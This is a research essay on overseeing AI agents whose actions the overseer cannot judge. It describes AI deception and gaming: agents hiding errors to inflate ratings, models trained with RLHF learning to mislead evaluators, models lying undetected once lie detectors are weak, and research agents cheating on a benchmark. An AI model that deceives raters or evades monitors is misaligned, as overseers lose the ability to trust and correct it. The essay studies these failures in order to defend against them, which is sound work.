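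When the manager can't judge some contracts, the company has to choose between correct ratings and representative ones. A random sample is representative, but it includes the manager's mistakes as often as they occur. If the company could leave out every contract the manager can't judge, the remaining ratings would be correct but would no longer represent the contracts the agent signs. The argument from the unpredictable coin would not cover the omitted contracts, and the agent's behaviour on them would depend on how the predictor generalizes. In practice, the manager often can't tell which contracts to leave out.

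### The human simulator and the direct translator

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes the best-known version of this problem. In it, a hypothetical AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A prediction model forecasts what the camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the system carries out the sequence whose forecast looks best to people. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake, or put a false picture in front of the camera, and its forecast would still look perfect.

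The prediction model must represent the tampering somewhere in its internal state, since it couldn't otherwise predict the false picture. The report proposes training a *reporter*, an added component that reads this internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People would train it on scenes simple enough for them to be sure of the answers.

Two different reporters could result from that training. A *direct translator* converts the model's own account of events into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from watching the video. They give the same answers about every scene that people understand, so they have the same training loss, and it isn't obvious which one training would produce. If people mislabel some scenes, the human simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces their mistakes. When undetectable tampering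 hides a theft, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that all is well. The purchasing company's predictor of ratings is a human simulator, but its predictor of merit needs both a direct translator and knowledge of what the company values.

Christiano and colleagues then looked for training data that would separate the two reporters. They proposed one strategy at a time and tried to think of a case in which it would fail:

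- One person operates the vault, tries to fool a second person, and then labels what really happened. These labels are correct where an observer would be wrong. But a reporter could still match them by reasoning as well as possible with human concepts, like an observer who checks all 100 software weaknesses that a person might think of. It would miss tampering that relies on physics no human knows.
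- AI assistants help people learn more about the world before they label anything. But the prediction model may acquire some knowledge far more cheaply than anyone can turn it into explanations people understand, so the people would still be behind.
- A program searches directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the best picture might have no place for ordinary things like diamonds, and people couldn't use it to answer the question.

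The purchasing company could easily copy the first strategy by having an expert draft contracts with hidden traps and label them, which would probably help. The report rejects a strategy if the researchers can describe any case, however unlikely, in which it fails. Its counterexamples therefore show that these strategies offer no guarantee, but not that they usually fail.

Another approach is to leave the data alone and penalize human simulators during training. A human simulator uses only what the video shows, so one could reward a reporter whose answers change when other parts of the model's state change. But the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes how a reporter could earn this reward without being any more honest. It could use the rest of the state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the many stories that fit the video, so that its answers vary with the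 state.

The 2021 report expressed optimism that significant progress would come by the end of 2022. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) still described the problem as unsolved. Researchers have made more progress on narrower versions of it, such as finding signals inside language models that separate true statements from false ones, but these methods have proved fragile.

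### Raters who see only part of what happened

A competent rater can still misjudge an action when some of the events are out of sight. Someone who rates a chatbot's answer doesn't see the web pages the chatbot read, and the purchasing manager sees invoices but not the supplier's factory. Lang and colleagues worked out what training does in this situation.

Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s. The rater sees only an observation o(s), such as a log file, and assigns a probability B(s′ | o(s)) to each course of events s′ that might lie behind it. The ratings then reflect

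G_obs(s) = sum over s′ of B(s′ | o(s)) × G(s′)

which is the value the rater expects, given what they saw. Standard training with unlimited comparisons would produce an agent that maximizes the average of G_obs instead of G. Sampling error is zero in this analysis, so more checks of the same kind would change nothing.

Lang and colleagues define two failures by comparing an agent with one that is truly best. *Deceptive inflation* means that the agent makes the rater overestimate its results more, and looks better for it. *Overjustification* means that the agent makes the rater underestimate its results less, but gets worse results in the process. The researchers prove that a top-rated agent that isn't truly best must show at least one of these failures compared with any truly best agent that isn't also top-rated. The proof assumes that each course of events always produces the same observation.

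In their main example, an agent installs graphics drivers and may then try to install a second package, CUDA. The drivers alone are worth 1 point. The total is 11 if CUDA installs successfully and −4 if it fails. The agent can add a short command that suppresses error messages, and a failure hidden in this way brings the total to −5, because the user minds being kept in the dark. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. Let h be the probability that the user assigns to a hidden failure. A silent log then looks worth

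h × (−5) + (1 − h) × 1 = 1 − 6h

The table gives the true average value of each choice, followed by its value as it appears to the user:

| Agent's choice | Success 50% likely, h = 0.5 | Success 10% likely, h = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Try, and log everything | 3.5, appears 3.5 | −2.5, appears −2.5 |
| Try, and hide any errors | 3.0, appears 4.5 | −3.4, appears −2.9 |
| Don't try | 1.0, appears −2.0 | 1.0, appears −4.4 |

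In the first case, the agent should log everything but learns to hide its errors, which is called deceptive inflation. In the second, installation is almost certain to fail, so the agent should not attempt it. But the user is suspicious and would take an empty log as a sign of a cover-up, so the agent tries anyway to get a failure on record. This is called overjustification. When Lang and colleagues trained simulated agents on these two cases, the agents made the same choices.

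With these values, the user can prevent the hiding only by assigning it a probability above 5/6 (about 83%), and suspicion that high causes the second problem when success is unlikely. Similarly, a suspicious purchasing manager could teach the agent to commission an expensive inspection report for every box of valves.

These examples are deliberately tiny, and the theory assumes that the rater doesn't know how the agent generally behaves. A rater who knew the agent's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would get the average value right even without seeing anything. The theory also leaves out agents that tell the rater what happened. The purchasing agent's memo gives it another way to shape what the manager believes, so the real situation could be worse than the theory suggests.

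### Modelling what the rater believed

In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People who watched the video sometimes thought it had succeeded when the hand was only in front of the ball, and their good ratings taught the robot to put its hand there. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose treating such a rating as a judgment of what the rater believed had happened. If the raters believed the hand was holding the ball, their approval is evidence that holding the ball is good.

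The theory treats a rating as the sum of the values the rater places on the features they believe are present. In a simplified version of its coding example, with made-up numbers, valid code is worth 5 points, simplicity adds 1, and a security hole subtracts 10. The rater gives 5 to a valid program and 6 to a valid, simple one. A learner given the features the rater noticed can work out the values of validity and simplicity from these two ratings.

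Suppose the first program has a security hole that the rater missed. No rating so far depends on the value of security holes, so the ratings fit equally well whether a hole is worth −10 or +10, and a system that can recognise holes might conclude that they are desirable. But if the rater notices a hole in a third program, which is otherwise merely valid, and rates that program −5, then a hole must be worth −5 − 5 = −10. The system can then calculate that the first program deserves −5, although the rater gave it 5.

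Lang and Forré prove a general version of this. The ratings determine the value of every possible outcome if the rater's beliefs, across all the cases they rated, cover the combinations of features that can occur. (In linear algebra terms, each outcome's list of features must be a weighted sum of the lists that the rater believed described the cases.) The rater may misread many cases, but must notice each kind of problem at least some of the time.

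This offers the purchasing company some hope. Suppose the manager happens to understand the pricing formula in 2 of the 50 contracts that contain it. Ordinary training averages the ratings and predicts

(48 × 0.90 + 2 × 0.20) / 50 = 0.87

for contracts of this kind. A learner that knew which two the manager had understood would predict 0.20 for all 50. To tell it, the manager would have to write down what they noticed in each contract, so the written critiques that helped Ye and Benton's proxies could be useful here as well.

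Some ambiguity remains if raters never notice a problem or if the cases overlap in an unlucky way. In the software example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, so the ratings can't distinguish the two. Lang and colleagues tried giving the learner a correct model of the user's beliefs in four small test cases where ordinary training failed. The learner found the best behaviour in three, though they thought one of those successes was luck. In the fourth, the left-hand case in the table above, the agent still hid its errors.

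In practice, nobody has a list of everything a rater cares about, let alone what they believed about each case. Lang and Forré suggest using a capable language model's internal signals to represent what is really present, and those of an adapted copy to represent what the rater believes. The copy could be an earlier, less capable version, or the same model instructed to think like a typical human evaluator. A program would use the ratings to learn a value for each of the copy's signals, then apply those values to the original model's signals.

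Lang and Forré haven't tested this, and they call imitating the rater's beliefs the most speculative part. They point out that a model's internal signals sometimes show that a statement is false even when the model writes that it is true. Telling the copy to think like a human might therefore change what it writes without giving its internal signals a human's blind spots.

### Can a model do better than its raters?

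Theory leaves open which predictor training will find, so researchers have tried to measure it. They can't test a model on questions that nobody can answer, because nobody could mark the results. In 2023 Burns and colleagues introduced a substitute called *weak-to-strong generalization*, in which a small model plays the limited human. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the three steps:

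1. Train a small model on correct labels. This is the weak teacher.
2. Train a large model on labels produced by the weak teacher.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the ceiling.

The share of the gap that the large model recovers is

(student − weak teacher) / (ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90%, and the student reaches 75%, it has recovered half the gap. The share recovered ranges from zero, for a student that copies all its teacher's mistakes as a human simulator would, to 100%, for a student that copies none of them. Burns and colleagues also tried rewarding the student for confidence in its own predictions, to make it less likely to copy a label that conflicted with them.

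Results from 2025 suggest that students surpass their teachers less reliably when the teacher is much weaker or the material is unfamiliar to it, which is when surpassing the teacher would matter most. In *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025), models improved more when teacher and student were close in size than when a model with 1.5 billion parameters taught one with 7 billion. The gap between a purchasing manager and a highly capable agent could be much wider. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) had teachers label images unlike those they had trained on, to imitate people labeling unfamiliar material. The student ended up worse than its teacher for 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

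*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) also gives a theoretical reason for caution. It shows that, within its statistical framework, training briefly on biased labels doesn't converge on the correct answer, however much data there is.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, reports the most impressive result. The teacher was a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, the student was a Qwen model with 4 billion, and the main task was to pick the better of two chatbot answers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as independent research agents, then recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000. The test questions came partly from different collections than the training questions.

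One of the agents' methods, which recovered 78%, resembles a cruder version of Lang and Forré's idea. It estimated when the weak teacher tends to be wrong and used the strong model's own predictions to correct the labels in those cases.

The agents owed much of their success to a program that the purchasing company wouldn't have. It held the correct answers, and the agents could submit predictions to it as often as they liked and get back the share of the gap recovered. The final student learned from weak labels, but the agents chose the training method with the help of true ones. They also cheated, for instance by exploiting the fact that the most common answer to a maths problem is often correct. Wen and colleagues tried two of the methods on new tasks. The best one worked on both maths and code, while the other worked only on maths. When they tried the error-correcting method in Anthropic's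 training system with a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was within the noise. They suspected they hadn't found a good way to draw out that model's opinions.

The whole design also uses a tiny model's errors to stand in for a manager's, and they are probably a poor substitute. Large language models learn from human writing and can predict many human misconceptions, so they may copy human mistakes much more easily than another model's. If so, these experiments overstate how much of the gap a student would recover when trained on human ratings.

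### From easy cases to hard ones

The alternative is to train only on cases that raters can judge, where the labels are correct, and hope the model generalizes to the rest. This was also the 2021 report's first strategy. Early results were encouraging. Lang and Forré cite a 2024 study in which language models trained on easy science and maths questions also did well on hard ones.

Later work is less encouraging. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, then trained and tested models of several families and sizes on different levels. Training helped less the further apart the training and test levels were, whether the test questions were harder or easier. So if a manager can judge routine orders, the predictor will probably do reasonably well on orders slightly beyond the manager's competence and worse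 on the most complicated contracts.

Some methods don't use human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) used a program to search for a set of labels that were logically consistent and that the model could easily predict from one another. In one test, the task was to identify which of two blog posts a man had written. People were right only 60% of the time on the test posts, and the models could do far better. Prompting a model with the human labels failed to bring out its full ability, an example of bad ratings limiting a predictor's performance.

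The method failed in the same study when the researchers defined good poems as those containing the word "sun". The program did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connects that preference with a poem's quality. Approval depends on both facts and preferences. A model might know without being told that the pricing formula will double the cost, but it has to learn from somebody how much the company would mind.

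In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual tests make all these methods look too good. In most test collections, the statements differ most noticeably in whether they are true, about half of them are true, and every question has an answer the model can find. The researchers built collections that each lack one of these properties, and used them to test both unsupervised methods and methods that learn from easy cases.

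The first challenge used school maths problems, each with a correct and an incorrect solution, and made one of the two solutions stand out at random, for example by adding to the prompt that a character agrees with it. The methods became less accurate, and the most noticeable features reduced accuracy the most. In another test, the methods were supposed to sort political statements by whether they were factually correct, but most sorted them by political leaning instead.

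The other two challenges also have counterparts in purchasing. A method that has to learn to recognise malicious computer commands from examples that are 99% or 100% harmless is in much the same position as a predictor that sees almost only fair contracts. Some questions may be beyond the model too, and its predictions on those should be uncertain. All existing methods did significantly worse on the new collections than on ordinary ones. Combining several predictors, or combining easy labels with unsupervised training, helped only sometimes.

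Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that may be more noticeable to a model than truth. This seems especially likely for an approval predictor, because it trains on one person's opinions. The manager's likely opinion of a contract may be much more noticeable to it than the contract's actual cost. The tests are still artificial, and they use fairly small models that have no chance to reason step by step before answering, so more capable systems might do better.

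### Yudkowsky's objection

A predictor could also fit every rating so far while tracking neither the principal's opinion nor the truth. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, raised this objection to Christiano's agents, as Christiano reports on Arbital.

Christiano argued that the agents should tolerate many errors in their model of the user. Even the vaguest understanding of people is enough to guess that they wouldn't approve of being killed. He compared the correct interpretation of a person's preferences to the centre of a huge crater of good-enough ones. An agent that lands anywhere in the crater will do sensible things, such as asking the user what to do, and so eventually correct its errors.

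Yudkowsky worried that a predictor might explain human choices with a general rule, such as that people approve of whatever maximizes expected utility. The predictor's version of utility, or of how to reason about it, might differ from people's in ways that don't matter in ordinary cases. In an unusual case, the rule could then lead it to predict that users would approve of something irreversible, even being killed.

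Christiano was "not impressed" and replied that such a prediction would be objectively bad. The dispute is therefore about how hard it would be for the predictor to detect that the prediction was bad, or at least uncertain. He conceded that it may look comically wrong to us partly because we are humans predicting other humans. Another reader, Ryan Carey, thought the crater argument worked for an agent that picks from the kinds of actions people usually take, but an agent that searches all possible actions for the best one could still find a catastrophic exception.

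Language models have strengthened Christiano's side of this dispute. They learn from an enormous amount of human writing, and a current model could easily predict that people object to being killed. Carey's point still applies to an agent that searches hard enough. But Christiano's reply only covers actions that people would recognise as bad. With the hidden formula, 0.90 is an accurate prediction of the manager's rating, and a better predictor of people would be more certain of it. A random check wouldn't expose the problem, because the manager's real rating would match the predicted one. It could expose the error Yudkowsky described, where the real rating would be far below the prediction, if the first such action weren't already a disaster.

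## Do sampled checks still work when the principal cannot judge the sampled actions?

A random check of the purchasing agent can mislead the company in two ways. *Sampling error* comes from reviewing only some orders, and *judgment error*, which auditors call nonsampling risk, comes from rating a reviewed order wrongly. Reviewing more orders reduces sampling error but not judgment error.

Suppose 5% of orders are harmful, reviewers notice only one harmful order in five, and they never object to a harmless one. On average they would find:

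| Orders reviewed | Harmful orders among them | Harmful orders noticed | Estimated harm rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 10 | 1% | ±0.6 points |
| 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 1% | ±0.2 points |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 1% | ±0.06 points |

The margins show only the sampling error, so the estimate looks better and better while staying four points too low. Combining the two kinds of error gives a typical total of

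√(0.04² + 0.01 × 0.99 / n)

where n is the number of reviews. This is 4.01 points for 1,000 reviews and 4.00 points for 100,000. If reviewers erred equally often in both directions, their mistakes would mostly cancel out in a large sample. Missed harms don't cancel because every one of them lowers the estimate.

### Estimating what reviewers miss

Epidemiologists have the same problem with a test that detects only some infected people. If the test never gives a false alarm, they divide the share of positive results by the detection rate. For the orders, 1% divided by 0.2 gives the true rate of 5%. If reviewers also flag a fraction f of harmless orders, the formula becomes

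true rate = (flagged share − f) / (d − f)

where d is the detection rate. With false alarms on 1% of harmless orders, reviewers would flag 1.95% of all orders, and (0.0195 − 0.01) / (0.2 − 0.01) is again 5%.

The correction multiplies the sampling error too. With 1,000 reviews and no false alarms, the company's estimate is 5% plus or minus about 3 points, so more reviews become useful again. But the estimate is accurate only if the company has the right detection rate. It would be 2% if the company believed its reviewers caught half of all harmful orders, and 10% if it believed they caught a tenth.

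Ordinary reviews can't supply the detection rate, because a harmful order that the manager missed looks just like a good one in the records. Adding a second reviewer makes it possible to estimate the total number of harmful orders, but the standard estimate assumes that the reviewers miss orders independently. For example, if 50 of 1,000 orders are harmful and two people reviewing all 1,000 each notice 10 harmful ones, with 2 in common, the estimate is 10 × 10 / 2 = 50, which is correct. If instead 10 of the 50 are obvious and the rest are subtle, both reviewers notice the same 10, and the estimate is 10 × 10 / 10 = 10.

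The company therefore needs cases with known answers, which it can plant. Suppose it slips 50 orders with known faults into the manager's reviews, and the manager catches 10. The detection rate is probably between 10% and 34%, so an observed harm rate of 1% becomes a corrected rate of roughly 3% to 10%. Sampling error in the real reviews would widen that range. Anthropic measured its testers' detection rate in the same way, by planting dangerous commands.

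Planted cases are easy to make, but the people who write them can include only faults they understand. If the manager catches half of the planted faults and a fifth of the real ones, the corrected estimate of the fault rate is 2% when the true rate is 5%. Old contracts whose faults came to light years later are more realistic, and the company could show them to reviewers who haven't seen them before. But these may still be easier to judge than the agent's current contracts if the agent has been trained on the reviewers' approval since the old ones were written.

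### When training changes what reviewers notice

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback; Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured how such training affects people's detection rate. The study used two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, a model wrote a program to solve a problem.

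The researchers recruited 35 people to judge answers to the story questions and 10 programming students to judge the programs. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer or ten minutes for each program, and earned more when they judged correctly. For each task, the evaluators judged outputs on 250 questions from before and after training, without knowing which was which. For the stories, the researchers tried two approval predictors, one trained on people's votes between chatbots and the other on judgments of similar arguments. For the programs, they rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests of each program, because evaluators had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

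| | Stories, chatbot votes | Stories, judgments of arguments | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +9.4 points | +6.0 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs approved | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three. The trained story model's wrong answers came with more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. The trained model's programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones, so laziness doesn't explain the result.

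An old detection rate can also mislead. Evaluators caught about 70% of wrong programs before training and 52% afterwards. If half the programs were wrong both times and there were no false alarms, evaluators would flag 35% of programs before training and 26% afterwards. A company that divided both figures by the old 70% detection rate would conclude that training had reduced the error rate from 50% to 37%, when training had only made the errors harder to detect. The detection rate therefore has to be measured again with new planted cases as the agent changes.

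Later work cast doubt on the cause of these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the study's code cut the stories so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The approval predictors never saw the stories. The model therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly, and learned to sound convincing instead. In the researchers' rerun, it gave the same letter as its answer about 98% of the time.

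Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the chatbot-vote predictor, a newer model, step-by-step reasoning and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original study. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as predicted approval rose. They also found that the code had cut off about a third of the programming problems, but they didn't rerun that experiment or repeat any of the tests with human evaluators.

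*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original researchers' reply. They say that cutting long inputs is common in popular training software, and that they hid the stories from one predictor to imitate people without time to check a long document. But their paper had presented the training as standard and didn't mention either choice.

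The critique greatly weakens the study as evidence about ordinary chatbot training, but less so as evidence about actions the principal can't judge. A predictor that can't see the story is in much the same position as a manager who can't understand the contract, and training with that predictor rewarded persuasion. When the predictor could check the story and the model could read it, training rewarded correct answers. The experiment is still a poor model of how a very capable agent would behave, because such an agent might know the right answer when its principal doesn't.

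### Longer reviews and later ones

The simplest remedy is to spend more time on each check, which a small sample makes affordable. Suppose the manager notices 20% of harmful orders in an hour and 60% in ten hours. With 1,000 hours, the choice is:

| Reviews | Expected estimate, if 5% are harmful | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of one hour | 1% | 4.0 points |
| 100 of ten hours | 3% | 2.6 points |

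The longer reviews have much more sampling error but are still more accurate overall. The detection rates are invented, but extra time can make a big difference. In Wen and colleagues' story task, groups of three to five people with no time limit provided the correct answers, and evaluators with three minutes disagreed with those answers about 40% to 60% of the time.

If each review takes very long, the company learns little about the orders it didn't review. If a fault takes 40 hours to find, the manager can investigate only 25 orders a year. Finding nothing wrong in 25 orders shows only that fewer than about 11% of all orders are bad. No realistic amount of review time would help with the earlier contracts that contain the hidden pricing formula.

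Waiting would help with those contracts, because the extra cost shows up within two years. The company could rate a random sample of contracts at signing and rate the same contracts again two years later. Claude users gave low ratings to conversations they had come to regret, which is a hint that later ratings can work.

The delay is a serious problem. The agent can sign bad contracts for two years before anyone knows to object, and if the harm is irreversible, even a correct rating comes too late. Outcomes also depend on luck as well as judgment, and some faults are never discovered. Training on outcomes rewards the agent for making results look good, as the MONA experiments showed.

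The company can avoid some of that pressure by using outcomes to test its reviewers instead of using them to train the agent directly. If the manager approved 40 of the 50 sampled contracts that later went wrong, he caught at most 20% of the faulty contracts in the sample at signing, since some faults may still be hidden. The manager can then study those 40 contracts to learn what to look for.

### Help from other AI systems

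The manager could also ask another AI system to look for faults. Current models can catch things that people overlook. For example, Anthropic's permission classifier caught most of the planted commands, though anyone paying attention would have seen that these were dangerous.

A more ambitious version is *debate*, which the safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies on. Two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions, and a person decides who is right. An honest debater is meant to direct the judge to the one clause that matters, so the judge doesn't have to study the whole contract. In experiments in 2023 and 2024, debate helped judges who couldn't read the full text of a story reach the right answers about it. Debate can fail when an argument has too many steps. Suppose a debater defends a bad contract with a calculation of 1,000 steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may know that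 the conclusion is false but be unable to find the wrong step, so the judge has no reason to believe the objection. Researchers call this an *obfuscated argument*.

Wen and colleagues noted that most research on helping evaluators hasn't tested whether the help works on subtle, misleading errors. A company should therefore also plant such errors to test whether its assistant catches them. The average quality of the assistant's criticism matters less than how often it finds faults the manager would otherwise miss.

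### Sending suspected lies to careful reviewers

An AI system's internal signals may reveal deception that its words conceal. Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, tested a scheme that uses these signals to decide which answers deserve an expensive review:

1. Expensive reviewers label a small set of answers as truthful or deceptive.
2. A simple classifier learns from those labels to recognise deception in the model's internal signals.
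3. The classifier scans the remaining answers. Expensive reviewers rate the ones it flags, and cheap reviewers rate the others.
4. The language model trains on the combined ratings.

The researchers simulated both groups of reviewers. Cheap reviewers preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73% of the time, while expensive reviewers nearly always preferred the truth. The model could therefore still gain from lying if it avoided the detector. The dataset had about 65,000 conversations, each with one truthful and one deceptive answer, and the researchers normally set aside 5% of it to train the detector.

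The results depended heavily on how many lies the detector caught. With the training method that let the model try out its own answers, the model lied 8% of the time when the detector caught 95% of lies, and 93% of the time when it caught 57%. In the second case, the lies nearly always failed to trigger the detector. Most answers abruptly became deceptive once the detector caught fewer than about 70% to 75% of lies.

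Another method, which trained only on answers written beforehand, held the rate of lying below 25% at realistic detection rates. Cundy and Gleave think the methods differ because a model that generates many answers to each question gets direct feedback on which lies succeed. Penalizing the model for moving far from its fairly honest starting point also helped. Both precautions limit what the model can learn, so they may also limit how much training improves it.

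Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, repeated the test with models of up to 405 billion parameters. With a detector that caught 99% of lies, the share of answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest. This is encouraging because larger models could have turned out to be better at evading the detector. But 14% is still a lot, and the researchers ran few experiments with the largest model.

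The detector did worse on material unlike its training data. When Hollinsworth and colleagues trained it on one collection of truths and lies and used it on another, it still kept deception fairly low but raised many more false alarms. For one family of models, it flagged over 30% of truthful answers when set to catch 90% of lies.

False alarms matter a great deal to a company with little time for reviews. Suppose 2% of the purchasing agent's million memos are deceptive, and the detector catches 90% of these:

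| Honest memos wrongly flagged | All memos flagged | Deceptive memos in 1,000 flagged ones |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 47,400 | About 380 |
| 30% | 312,000 | About 58 |

A random sample of 1,000 memos would contain about 20 deceptive ones, so flagging makes better use of the manager's time in both cases. The manager should still review some memos at random, because reviewing only flagged memos would not reveal the lies that the detector missed.

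These experiments help less with actions the principal cannot judge than their results might suggest. In them, a lie was a statement that contradicted information in the conversation, so anyone who read the conversation carefully could recognise it. Nobody could label examples of lies about the contracts with the hidden formula, so a detector for such lies would have to learn from lies that are easier to recognise. What it learned might not transfer. In a test by Wen and colleagues, a detector that worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code did little better than chance on their own model's wrong programs. That may be because those programs were honest mistakes, which a lie detector can't find.

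### Dividing a question among specialists

Sometimes no single person can answer a question, but several people can each rule out one answer. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) gives the example of a cardiologist who can't diagnose a patient but can say the problem isn't the heart.

Suppose the purchasing agent diagnoses faults in the factory, and each fault has exactly one of four causes: a valve, a pump, the wiring or the software. The company has a specialist for each. For every fault in the sample, a program picks one specialist at random and asks only whether the cause lies in their field. If the specialist says yes, the company knows the cause, and if not, it can rule out one of the four.

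Let K be the number of possible answers, and q the share of the "no" cases in which the agent had avoided the answer that the specialist ruled out. Yin and colleagues show that the agent's accuracy can be estimated as

A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2)

If the agent avoids the excluded answer 90% of the time, its accuracy is 3 × 0.9 − 2 = 70%. This formula is another form of the correction from disease testing. When the agent is wrong, a "no" has a 1 in 3 chance of excluding the answer it chose, so the detection rate is one third. Since specialists exclude 10% of the agent's answers, its error rate is 30%. The random choice of specialist sets the detection rate, so the company doesn't need any planted cases.

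The price is more reviews. To be as precise as with full answers, the company needs

1 + (K − 2) / A

times as many. With four possible causes and an accuracy of 70%, that is about 3.9 times as many, and with ten causes it is 12.4 times. Yin and colleagues report that the method gave accurate estimates on standard tests for language models, including medical and financial ones. They also used it to choose between designs for AI agents, which improved the agents' performance.

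The method needs a question with a fixed list of answers, exactly one of which is right, and specialists who reliably recognise what isn't in their field. Any error in q is multiplied by K − 1, so if specialists wrongly clear the agent's answer in 1% of cases, the estimated accuracy for four causes is 3 points too high. Most contracts don't meet these conditions. A lawyer, an accountant and an engineer could each approve their own part of a contract that does harm only because of how the parts interact. The method reduces judgment error when the necessary knowledge is spread among several people, but it can't help when nobody has it.

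### Counting "I cannot tell" as disapproval

Under the auditors' rule for items they can't examine, the manager would reject any order they can't judge, so the agent would gain nothing from a harmful order that merely confuses the manager.

Hollinsworth and colleagues tested something similar. They treated every flagged answer as bad without sending it to an expensive reviewer, so truthful answers that the detector flagged by mistake received the same low score as lies. When the detector caught at least 90% of lies, this produced about as little undetected deception as the full scheme, roughly 10% to 20%. The result also held in a test where the false-alarm rate reached about 50%.

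That result shows that harsh treatment of doubtful answers need not make a model less honest. It doesn't show the downsides of such treatment, because every choice in the experiment was between a truth and a lie, and the researchers didn't measure whether the answers became less useful. Suppose the manager can't assess 30 contracts, of which 27 would each save $50,000 and 3 would each lose $300,000. Rejecting all 30 gives up a net gain of $450,000. If each bad contract would instead lose $1 million, rejecting all 30 avoids a net loss of $1.65 million. The rule makes most sense where failures are severe, but a company that can't assess the contracts may not know how severe the failures would be.

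It is also unclear how much the manager should have to understand about an action before approving it. Almost every action has some consequences that people don't understand, so a manager who demanded complete understanding would reject almost everything. A workable rule would list the things the manager must understand, such as the total cost over the life of the contract, how to end it, and the most the company could lose. The agent could still follow this rule and place an order that did harm in some other way.

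The larger weakness is that a misled reviewer often feels sure. After the model was trained, Wen and colleagues' evaluators more often marked its wrong story answers as correct with 100% confidence, and its wrong programs as correct with 75% confidence. Rejecting everything they were less than 100% sure of would have caught many of the bad programs, along with many good ones, but it would have missed those wrong story answers.

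### Must the principal know what the agent knows?

Christiano called the underlying problem *informed oversight*. Arbital's *Informed oversight* describes an overseer B who rewards an agent A. Let U(y) be the true value to B of an action y, and B(y) the reward that B gives it. The agent will try to do what is really best if B(y) is an "efficient" estimate of U(y) relative to A. That means the agent can't use anything it knows to predict where the rating is too high or too low:

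E_A[B(y)] = E_A[U(y)]

for every action y, where E_A averages over everything A is unsure of.

This condition allows the manager to make mistakes. If ratings are off by 0.10 in directions the agent can't foresee, the contract with the highest expected rating is still the best one as far as the agent can tell. But if the agent understands the hidden formula, it expects a rating of 0.90 for a contract it knows deserves 0.20. If the agent doesn't understand the formula either, it may sign such contracts by mistake, but it can't deliberately look for them.

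The overseer can fail to meet the condition even if it is much smarter than the agent. Christiano's original example was plagiarism. An agent asked for an original picture could copy an obscure one, and a judge who knows far more about art might still not recognise it. Unlike the judge, the agent knows where the picture came from.

Christiano therefore requires that the overseer be able to find out everything the agent knows about how good an action is. He considered this easier than understanding every detail of how the agent works. A linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, probably contains no knowledge that its user lacks, although fitting it is much quicker than designing the model by hand. For a more complex agent, the overseer could study the same training data and look for knowledge in the agent's internal signals.

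Christiano doubted that giving the overseer the agent's training data would remain enough once the agent could think for itself. Training rewards good actions, so if reasoning helps an agent find them, training will produce an agent that reasons. Such an agent can draw conclusions from what it has learned that an overseer with the same data might not. Christiano thought access to the data was a reason to believe that informed oversight might be possible, but he did not consider the problem solved.

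Christiano still hoped that AI supervisors could narrow the gap. In a simplified version of the plan, people train an agent by evaluating a random sample of its decisions with the help of other AI systems. The evaluations must be good enough that an action predictably gets a low rating if the agent knows people would dislike it on reflection. Such evaluations would be costly, and his rule of thumb was that an overseer ten times as expensive as the agent must evaluate fewer than a tenth of its actions. At the company's sampling rate, each review could cost nearly a thousand times as much as the decision it checks.

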